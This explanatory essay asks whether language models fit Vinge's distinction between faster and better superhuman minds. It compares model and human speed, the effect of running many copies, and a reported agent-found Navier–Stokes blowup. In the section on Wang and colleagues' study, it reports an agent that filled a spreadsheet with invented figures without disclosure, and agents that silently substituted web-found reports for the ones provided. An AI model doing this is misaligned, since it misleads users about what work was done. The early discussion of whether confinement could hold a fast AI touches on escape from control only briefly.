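# Do language models fit the distinction between faster minds and better minds?

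## Vinge's distinction between faster minds and better minds

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far exceeds people in nearly every field of thought. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named two forms it might take. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that thinks much faster than a human, so it has the same thoughts in less time. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind that surpasses humans in more than speed, and it might have thoughts that no person would reach in any amount of time.

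Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to place in this scheme. They write far faster than people and know about more fields than any person does, and a company can run many thousands of copies of one at once. But they do worse than people on some reasoning tasks. Whether they are faster minds, better minds or neither depends first on what the two terms mean, and Vinge introduced both in a few sentences.

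### The passage in the 1993 essay

Vinge wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge argued that technology would soon create beings of greater than human intelligence, after which the old ways of forecasting would stop working. Vinge called this event the Singularity and expected it between 2005 and 2030. It might come through computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge did not specify at the start of the essay what about this intelligence would be greater than human.

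The first account comes in a parenthesis within an argument about safety. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could keep superhuman machines in physical confinement. Vinge argues that confinement would not hold a fast enough thinker, and asks readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. The prisoner is no cleverer than the masters and only has more time to think. Vinge calls this "fast thinking" weak superhumanity. He adds that such a being would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million to one is tens of thousands of years of its own time. A likely reason appears later in the essay, where Vinge writes that a mind that never grows in capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating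 tape loop than a person.

Strong superhumanity, in Vinge's words, "would be more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". Vinge concedes that it is hard to be more precise, and illustrates the difference with a dog whose mind runs at very high speed for a thousand years without reaching any human insight. Most speculation about superintelligence, Vinge writes, seems to rest on the weak model, although the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong one. Later in the essay, Vinge names some essential features of strong superhumanity, including communication at bandwidths far above speech or writing and the copying and merging of parts of a self, but does not distinguish the strong form from the weak one any more precisely.

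The passage supports a test for each term, though Vinge did not turn the terms into tests. A system is weakly superhuman if it thinks at human quality but faster than a human. It is strongly superhuman if it does what no human mind could do at any speed. Vinge treats quality and speed as separate scales. The essay also mentions, as a far-fetched possibility, a human-equivalent machine on feeble hardware that would be "literally slow".

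Speed is harder to compare between minds than the phrase "clock speed" suggests. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) point out in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* that the brain has no central clock. They cite a comparison in which neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second and a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion, a ratio of ten million. But the brain does far more of its work in parallel, so we can't infer from this ratio how much faster a machine thinks. We can instead give a person and a machine the same task and compare their times, but a shorter time could reflect a better method rather than faster thinking. Vinge's account of human evolution gives an example. People can try out possibilities in their heads, a new ability that lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does.

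The test for strong superhumanity has a different problem. Nobody has watched a person think for a million years, so nobody knows where a sped-up human would get stuck. Taken literally, the test may be impossible for any computer to pass. A patient enough person with enough paper could carry out every arithmetical step of any program by hand, including a language model, and would in that sense have done whatever the program does. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar problem, that people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. The report excludes this case because it goes against the spirit of the term. Vinge's test needs a similar rule that the sped-up person must find the answer by understanding the problem and may not simply execute somebody else's procedure.

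The phrase "human-equivalent mind" raises a deeper difficulty. Weak superhumanity starts with a mind that matches a person's and makes it faster. Suppose a system knows more law, medicine and chemistry than anyone alive but fails at a puzzle that most adults solve. Its thinking is better than a person's in some areas and worse in others, so it is not weakly superhuman at any speed. Whether it is strongly superhuman depends on how many of its abilities have to exceed a person's. If one is enough, the label also covers very narrow programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Genewein and colleagues explicitly do not count such systems as superintelligence. If every ability has to, the uneven system gets neither label, and the distinction does not separate it from a pocket calculator.

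Vinge came close to describing this unevenness when he imagined machines that are "very human-like, yet with a one-sidedness" that would look like mental illness in a person. But he still counted them as human equivalents. Genewein and colleagues expect unevenness. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to qualify. The first AGI will therefore be superhuman on many tasks from the start. If that is right, there may never be a machine that is simply human-equivalent to speed up, as Vinge's weak form requires.

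### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the question at greater length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and distinguished three kinds of superintelligence instead of Vinge's two.

Bostrom defines speed superintelligence as a system that can do "all that a human intellect can do", but faster by several factors of ten. The simplest example would be a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's claim that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Speed superintelligence is the same idea as Vinge's weak superhumanity, and because its definition includes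 "all" that a human intellect can do, it also assumes a complete human mind.

Collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Firms and scientific fields already combine intellects in this way, but Bostrom's threshold is far above their performance, and increasing Earth's population by half would not be enough to reach it. The book's example is a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one in every ten billion people is a scientist of Newton's rank, that planet has 700,000 of them alive at once. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), an earlier Bostrom paper, took a narrower view and did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. Vinge's two terms do not cover the collective form, although the essay's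 routes to the Singularity include a network becoming superhumanly intelligent.

Quality superintelligence is a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". It corresponds to strong superhumanity, and Bostrom finds it as hard to describe as Vinge did. The book starts with minds that lack abilities most humans have. Chimpanzees and dolphins lack complex language and long-range planning, and making them faster or more numerous would not supply either. Some people cannot recognise a simple tune although the rest of their mind works normally, which suggests that particular talents need particular circuitry and do not follow from general processing power. Another kind of mind might therefore have talents that no human has. Bostrom uses this argument to make a higher quality of mind imaginable. It also suggests that quality is a collection of separate abilities, some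 of which a mind can have without the others, and that description fits an uneven system better than "vastly smarter" does.

It is debatable how distinct the three forms are. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. The guide casts doubt on whether the collective form is a separate way of being intelligent, since a group seems to be a means of getting things done faster or better. For example, one person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side are only a little quicker than one. A group needs a task that divides into parts, and its members need time to communicate. The guide treats a group's variety of knowledge and approach as an exception, though one fast mind might also vary its approach over time.

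Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct and indirect reach. Direct reach is what a system can do as it stands, and it differs among the forms. Speed suits long chains of steps where each depends on the one before. Numbers suit work that splits into parts or needs many perspectives. Quality would solve problems that neither speed nor numbers could, such as those whose parts are so entangled that nobody can check any piece on its own. Indirect reach includes whatever a system could do after first inventing the means. Bostrom argues that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. By the same reasoning, present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided people eventually build some form of superintelligence, but each of the three forms would get there sooner than people starting from today.

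The argument is sound within its scope, but it settles little about existing systems, because it concerns what a system could eventually bring about and a label for a present system has to describe what that system does now. It also assumes that the builder has every ability the building requires. A fast emulation of a capable engineer has those abilities by construction, whereas a million copies of an uneven system might all get stuck at the same point. Trazzi and Yampolskiy give a practical reason for distinguishing the forms. Limiting a machine's hardware until it runs at human speed rules out speed superintelligence, but the machine could still be superintelligent in quality.

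### How a language model works

A language model works on text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Its core is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, developers give the model a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. In further training, the model produces whole responses, and the procedure makes those that score well more likely. A response might score well because people found it helpful, for example.

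Training on human writing does not limit a language model to Vinge's weak form, a human-quality mind running at high speed. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) gives two reasons. The model has much more information to memorise and combine than any one writer had, and its further training rewards good responses without needing a person to demonstrate them first. Models also already appeared to beat people at the original training task of predicting the next word. None of this proves that a model reasons better than people.

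Once trained, the model writes one token at a time. It takes in the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A 900-word answer is about 1,200 tokens, so it takes about 1,200 rounds. When reading a given text, however, the model can process many tokens at once. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books within seconds.

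Writing a token is also the only way the model can carry a line of work forward, so developers train models to write reasoning tokens, text that works through a problem before the answer begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. A user who wants to know how fast such a model is has to look at wall-clock time, the time between setting the task and receiving the result, because a model that writes each token quickly may write many of them. The extra computing can also go into several attempts instead of one long chain. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes reasoning models as generating several outcomes and comparing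 them before selecting an answer, which makes the process behind a single reply a little like the work of a collective.

The trained model is a file that an operator can load onto as many machines as the operator has, and each simultaneous run is a copy. Genewein and colleagues stress that copying loses nothing and includes memory, so an operator can duplicate a run halfway through a task, with everything it has taken in so far, or stop it and resume later. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code runner. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. An agent therefore spends some of its running time waiting for tools, and a faster model does not shorten that wait.

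Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To place a model above or below people, they also need a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. That score depends on who is in the group, how long they had and what they could use. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. Genewein and colleagues call the human standard a moving target for this reason, and they specify theirs. They use "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard combines all three of Bostrom's forms, so a system that failed to meet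 it might have fallen short on any of them.

A thought experiment can separate speed from a mind's other qualities. If a brain emulation were slowed to the pace of a biological brain, it would be an ordinary human mind. If a language model were limited to a single copy running at a typist's pace, it would still draw on more reading than any person has done and still have the same gaps in its reasoning. Strictly speaking, then, it was never a sped-up human mind. Yet some of its apparent quality would take much longer to produce. A model that writes 40,000 reasoning tokens before it answers has written about 30,000 words, and at 40 words a minute the user would wait twelve and a half hours for the answer to begin.

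## How fast language models work compared with people

The wall-clock time that a language model needs for a task has three parts:

wall-clock time = time to read the input + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ output speed + time waiting for tools

Output speed is the number of tokens the model writes per second. An agent has to read what a tool returned before it can decide what to do next, so it reads and writes again at every step of a task, and the task takes as long as all its steps combined.

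Suppose an agent spends six minutes writing and four minutes waiting for a program's tests to finish. Writing ten times faster would cut the total from ten minutes to 4.6, but no writing speed could cut it below four.

### Why models read faster than they write

A model can read in parallel because it has the whole input from the start. As it reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses as working memory when it writes. It can't write in parallel in the same way because each new token depends on the ones before it, as *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) explains.

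Each of those steps is also slow, mostly because the chip has to move so much data. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), the chip must load all of the model's adjustable numbers and the cache from memory for every token the model writes. Suppose the numbers fill 100 gigabytes and the memory can deliver 5,000 gigabytes a second. One load takes a fiftieth of a second, so the model can't write more than 50 tokens a second, however quickly the chip does arithmetic. When the model reads, a single load serves thousands of tokens, and the speed of arithmetic becomes the limit instead.

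Operators make up for some of this waste by serving several users at once, so that each load produces one token for every user. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) describes this as the usual practice. It raises the machine's total output but doesn't make anyone's answer arrive sooner. Reasoning tokens lengthen each user's wait because they are all generated in the slow phase. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning work consists almost entirely of writing, and that its speed is limited by memory rather than arithmetic.

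People also read faster than they write, though the gap is smaller. *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. It put reading aloud, which is close to the pace of ordinary speech, at 183. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal and colleagues, 2018) found that 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 52 words a minute when copying sentences. People type much more slowly when they have to think of the words. In a small experiment by Karat and colleagues (1999), computer users copied text at about 33 words a minute and composed it at about 19.

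*GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 profile of an OpenAI model by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the model's writing speed as 45 to 49 tokens per second. That is a little over 2,000 words a minute, about forty times as fast as the average typist but only about eleven times as fast as someone reading aloud.

The lead in reading is much larger. Genewein and colleagues remark that models take in several books within seconds. If a model reads three 90,000-word books in ten seconds, it is roughly 6,800 times as fast as a person reading at Brysbaert's rate, who would need 19 hours. This ratio doesn't measure how well either understood the books.

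### What faster writing costs

Users can sometimes pay to reduce some of the delay. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the fast mode runs up to 2.5 times faster and costs twice as much per token, $80 instead of $40 for a million tokens of output. An operator can often make a model faster by sharing each machine among fewer users, but each user then has to cover more of the machine's cost.

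Another method takes advantage of the fact that language models read faster than they write. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model reads and checks the whole draft at once. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and continues from there. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias reported in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023) that drafting made a Google model two to three times faster without changing its output. The method requires extra computation, some of which goes into drafts that the large model throws away, and the gain shrinks when the text is hard to predict.

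Chip makers such as Groq and Cerebras address the memory problem by keeping the model's numbers in memory on the chip itself, where the processor can reach them much sooner. This memory holds relatively little for the space it takes up, so running a big model takes many chips or an exceptionally large one.

Diffusion models start with a block of random or blank tokens and revise the whole block over several rounds, instead of writing one token at a time. One round can finalize many tokens. Using fewer rounds produces an answer faster, but the model can't adjust tokens to fit each other when it finalizes them simultaneously, which may make the text worse.

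A user can also get faster output by choosing a lighter model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash before its July release and measured 304 tokens per second, more than six times GPT-6 Astra's speed.

### A worked example

A 1,000-word answer is about 1,333 tokens. At roughly 80 tokens per second, a model writes it in 17 seconds. A person typing 40 words a minute needs 25 minutes, so the model is about 90 times faster. If the model first writes 20,000 reasoning tokens, the total of 21,333 tokens takes almost four and a half minutes, which makes the model about 6 times faster than the person.

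The same sum with measured speeds from 2026 gives a wide spread. The times leave out reading and tools.

| Output speed | Answer alone | Times faster than the typist | With 20,000 reasoning tokens | Times faster than the typist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 tokens per second (GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort) | 30 seconds | 51 | 7.9 minutes | 3.2 |
| 80 tokens per second (round figure) | 17 seconds | 90 | 4.4 minutes | 5.6 |
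| 304 tokens per second (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 4.4 seconds | 340 | 1.2 minutes | 21 |

At 45 tokens per second, the model's lead disappears after about 66,000 reasoning tokens. That is a lot for a short essay, but models write that much on harder work. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used 27,000 output tokens per task on the firm's tests at maximum effort, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and got the same overall score.

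A model that writes faster can still take longer to finish if it writes more, as those two models show. Claude Fable 5.1 writes 69 tokens per second on its maximum setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, so its 78,000 tokens take 19 minutes. GPT-6 Astra writes 45 tokens per second, and its 27,000 tokens take ten minutes.

The example counts the model's thinking time but not the person's, because 40 words a minute is a typing speed. Karat and colleagues measured 19 words a minute for composing. At that rate, 1,000 words take 53 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra with reasoning tokens is about 7 times as fast as the person instead of about 3 times. The person would take even longer if the 1,000 words were the solution to a hard problem.

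### Whole tasks against human workers

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests what AI agents can do, has timed people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". METR doesn't publish exact times for the agents, because these vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it.

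METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take human experts, so it is easy to mistake for a measure of the model's speed. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent may finish such a task in a fraction of that time, or take longer.

Two features of METR's comparison probably make the agents' lead look larger than it would be in an office. The human experts come to each task without background knowledge, so METR expects them to be slower than someone who does similar work every day and knows the project. The comparison also covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks that the agents could never finish. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the 2025 model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on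 the rest.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, give a ratio for how fast AI agents work compared with people. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a company's web page. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either an OpenAI or an Anthropic model.

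The agents needed 88.6% less time than the people. Some of that difference could have come from agents giving up early, so the researchers made a second comparison using only tasks that both the agents and the people completed. On those tasks the agents needed 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast.

But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% below those of the people. Some of the failures looked like finished work. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, a trivial job for a person, and filled a spreadsheet with plausible made-up numbers without saying so. Others couldn't read the company reports they were given and searched the web for replacements. The people often did more than the instructions required. Two of the three who built a web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent's version suited only a laptop.

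A good part of the agents' advantage came from working differently. They wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly used the menus and windows of ordinary software. On tasks where both succeeded, agents took 96.4% fewer actions than people. That number exaggerates the difference, because the recordings might split one sentence of human typing into several actions, while an agent could enter a whole file in one. Still, METR explains its own finding in a similar way. Agents often write code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, they have less to look up, and many of them also write code faster.

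How much time the user saves depends on who has to check the result. About a quarter of the recorded human work involved AI tools. Freelancers who used AI for one step worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, but those who handed it the entire process were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and correcting its output. The researchers acknowledge that the users who handed over everything may also have been less skilled to begin with. In another trial, a person found the files that an agent had failed to locate and then let the agent do the analysis. Together they took 68.7% less time than the person alone, which is about three times as fast.

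The agents in this study are from 2025. Later models are far more capable, but their work can still be poor. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee. Success on paid freelance projects is also uneven, and it depends more on ability than on speed.

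### Minutes per task in late 2026

For the newest models, the most detailed timings come from Artificial Analysis, which runs each model through the nine benchmarks of its Intelligence Index. These include office projects, programming, physics problems and questions of fact. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines time per task as output tokens divided by output speed, and counts the wait for the first token as part of that speed. This time covers reading, reasoning and answering but not the time tools take, so someone using an agent would often wait longer.

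Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed the following times on 23 November 2026. The scores match those in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Each model ran at its highest effort setting, which allows the most reasoning.

| Model | Intelligence Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 41.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 14.1 |
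| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 25.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 10.0 |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, and only three of the models with a listed time were slower. All three scored much lower, so taking longer does not guarantee a good result. The slowest, Upstage's Solar Pro 4, took 63.5 minutes per task and scored 14. GPT-6.2 Astra came within three points of Claude Fable 5.2 in about a third of the time. The fastest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, took 0.6 minutes.

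Effort settings change a single model's time per task almost as much. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 3.1 minutes per task on low effort, 8.0 on high and 19.2 on maximum, with scores of 43, 55 and 57. The model wrote at nearly the same speed at each setting but wrote more at higher effort. Multiplying time by speed gives about 52,000 tokens per task at the maximum. Going from high to maximum effort added about eleven minutes and raised the score by two points. These scores suggest that the gains from extra time can shrink quickly, though whether still more reasoning could substitute for better reasoning is a separate question.

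The same firm's June 2026 figures ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 minutes per task for leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm has changed the tests in its index since the earlier figures, so the difference doesn't mean that models have become slower. In another example of length adding time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer per task in the June results than Claude Opus 4.8 because it used more tokens.

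Tasks that require a model to work through a screen can take longer still. OpenAI estimates in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software, compared with about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The faster model also did better on the benchmark, scoring 72.6% against 65.7%.

Neither OpenAI nor Artificial Analysis reports human times with these numbers, so we can't use them to calculate a ratio like the one from Wang and colleagues. The ratio would probably vary widely between tasks. One benchmark in the Intelligence Index, AA-Briefcase, consists of projects meant to last several weeks, with thousands of files. A person could spend days reading the files, so the models' far faster reading might matter more than anything else. Faster reading hardly helps on a puzzle with a short statement and a long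 solution.

### The distance from a factor of a million

Vinge's imprisoned mind thought a million times faster than its masters. At that rate, it would do an hour of human work in 3.6 milliseconds, while GPT-6 Astra needs about 22 milliseconds to write one token. Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence requires a smaller speedup of several factors of ten, but the speedup Wang and colleagues measured was only 8.5 times, less than a single factor of ten.

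Hourly comparisons understate machines' advantage because machines don't need evenings or weekends off. A person with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of its 168 hours. An agent that was 8.5 times faster and never stopped would do about 36 times as much in a week, if somebody kept giving it tasks it could do. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can keep up engineering work for days. But Vinge's figure is still nearly 28,000 times larger than 36.

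Reading is where language models come closest to the speed that Vinge and Bostrom imagined. They already get through a book in a few seconds, like Bostrom's emulation running at ten thousand times human speed. That emulation could also write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, which is harder for language models to match. GPT-6 Astra could write 80,000 words in about 40 minutes, but students spend most of their years on a thesis finding out what to write.

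A language model therefore has no single speedup comparable to Vinge's factor of a million. It reads text thousands of times faster than a person, gives answers it doesn't have to think about tens or hundreds of times faster, and completes many of the tasks it can do several times faster. Weak superhumanity would require one human-quality mind that was faster by a similar factor at everything. Part of the model's speed advantage on complete tasks comes from knowledge rather than faster thinking, as when an agent writes a correct program on the first attempt without looking anything up.

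## What running many copies adds

A doctor who finishes training has spent about twenty years in education, and the next doctor has to spend twenty years as well. What the first one learned sits in the connections of one brain, and nobody knows how to read those out and put them into another. A language model's learning sits in a file, so the developer pays for the training only once. The number of copies it can then run follows from a division:

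copies = computing power available ÷ computing power that one copy needs

### How many copies there could be

Available computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. OpenAI needs many of these for research and training, so only some can run finished models. One copy may need less than a whole chip, because a chip can serve several users at once. If, for illustration, half of the 1.7 million chips were free and each could run ten copies, OpenAI could run 8.5 million copies. A larger model would need more chips per copy.

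Some estimates count "digital workers" instead, which requires a further assumption about how much a worker writes. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, puts the worldwide number at 6.8 million. It assumes that a worker keeps a 40-hour week and produces about 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens per second of work. It also assumes that cloud services use only half their capacity so that they have a reserve for busy periods. One of its three methods takes the main AI providers' yearly revenue, about $90 billion, and calculates how many such workers that money would pay for. Since each worker occupies a machine for only 40 of the week's 168 hours, 6.8 million workers are equivalent to about 1.6 million copies running day and night.

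Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* also estimates about 7 million, but for OpenAI alone. The two numbers are close only because the estimates define a worker differently. If Epoch AI instead defines a worker by the computing power of a human brain, taken as 10^15 operations a second, the total falls to around 100,000. Epoch AI warns against reading the 7 million as jobs about to disappear, because people can do many tasks that current models fail at however much computing power they use.

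An operator can also run fewer copies on each machine to make each one faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 500 words a second. The forecast counts that speed as 50 times the speed of human thought. Each copy would be about 15 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, which writes about 34 words a second.

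### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest use of copies is to give all of them the same problem. Suppose one copy solves it with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, k copies all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts (p = 0.05) has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts (k = 100). If p is one in a thousand, it takes about 4,600 copies to reach 99%. If p is zero, adding copies doesn't help, so a million copies of Vinge's sped-up dog would do no better than one.

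Real models have problems of both kinds. GPT-5 sometimes solved a third of METR's two-hour tasks, and these are the only ones where extra attempts could clearly help. It never solved another third. If it had instead had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts each would have solved 98% of them. But METR runs each task only six times, and an agent with a one-in-ten chance of success fails six times in a row more than half the time. Some of the tasks GPT-5 never solved might therefore be solved if a hundred copies tried them.

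Somebody also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Programmers can often run tests, and mathematicians can have a computer check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Much other work has no such check. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is right and a reviewer accepts 1% of the wrong ones. On average, 10,000 copies would then produce one right answer and about 100 wrong ones that the reviewer can't tell from it.

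Without a checker, an operator can take the most common answer. This works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. But if the copies share a misconception, the most common answer will be wrong, and adding copies makes that more certain.

The formula is usually too optimistic for copies because it assumes independent attempts. Ten copies have exactly the same training, unlike ten doctors who went to different schools and saw different patients. The copies differ only in the randomness of their token choices and in any different instructions or information they receive. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites earlier research in which one agent often matched a team of agents running the same model.

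### Dividing one task

Copies can also split a task, and then the steps that have to happen in order set the limit. If a share s of the work is serial and n copies divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up for three serial shares.

| Copies | 1% serial | 10% serial | 50% serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
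| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | just under 10 | 2.0 |

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, 100 copies work about 9.2 times as fast as one, and adding another 9,900 raises that only to just under 10. Amdahl's law, which gives these figures, leaves out the time that copies spend explaining things to each other, so a real team would do worse.

METR relies on the same idea when it defines the length of a task. A thousand people or copies could finish a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems in an hour, so METR does not count them as a 1,000-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. More copies would help little with this kind of work and might harm it. Paliskara and colleagues cite a study of 260 team configurations by Kim and colleagues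 (2025), which found that coordination made agents less accurate on sequential tasks.

Some serial steps involve no thinking. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, gives the example of cancer research, which needs experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Neither a million copies nor a mind running a million times faster would avoid that wait. Better ideas might raise the share of experiments that succeed, but they don't speed up a trial.

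### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The best-known result from running many copies came in mathematics, in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long asked whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

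OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents found a blowup. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It had a new internal model, considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes solutions always stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up.

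One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that these equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training partway through.

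On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. The blowup is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof is eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole, because it depends on the outside force. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

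Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 hours to a working year, that is 440 years of full-time work. The true figure is probably lower, because many of the agents joined partway through.

These agent-hours differ from human hours. An agent writes far more in an hour than a person does. According to OpenAI, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or nearly 100 billion words. At the 19 words a minute that Karat and colleagues measured for people composing text, writing this much would take about 43,000 working years instead of 440. But much of it was probably repetition, since identical copies tend to have the same ideas and run into the same dead ends. A mathematician working for 440 years would also keep learning from experience throughout, while each agent had at most 88 hours to do so.

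Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, estimated that the computing for the effort cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

### The dispute over credit

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had been working on related problems with several AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Buckmaster's account in Live Science, on 15 August they found a blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth outside force. They announced it about twelve hours before OpenAI published.

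According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Buckmaster had also put drafts of the work into Codex, and says OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had trained the model on them. Buckmaster adds that the pair do not know whether OpenAI used their data, and that the statement is not an accusation against anyone.

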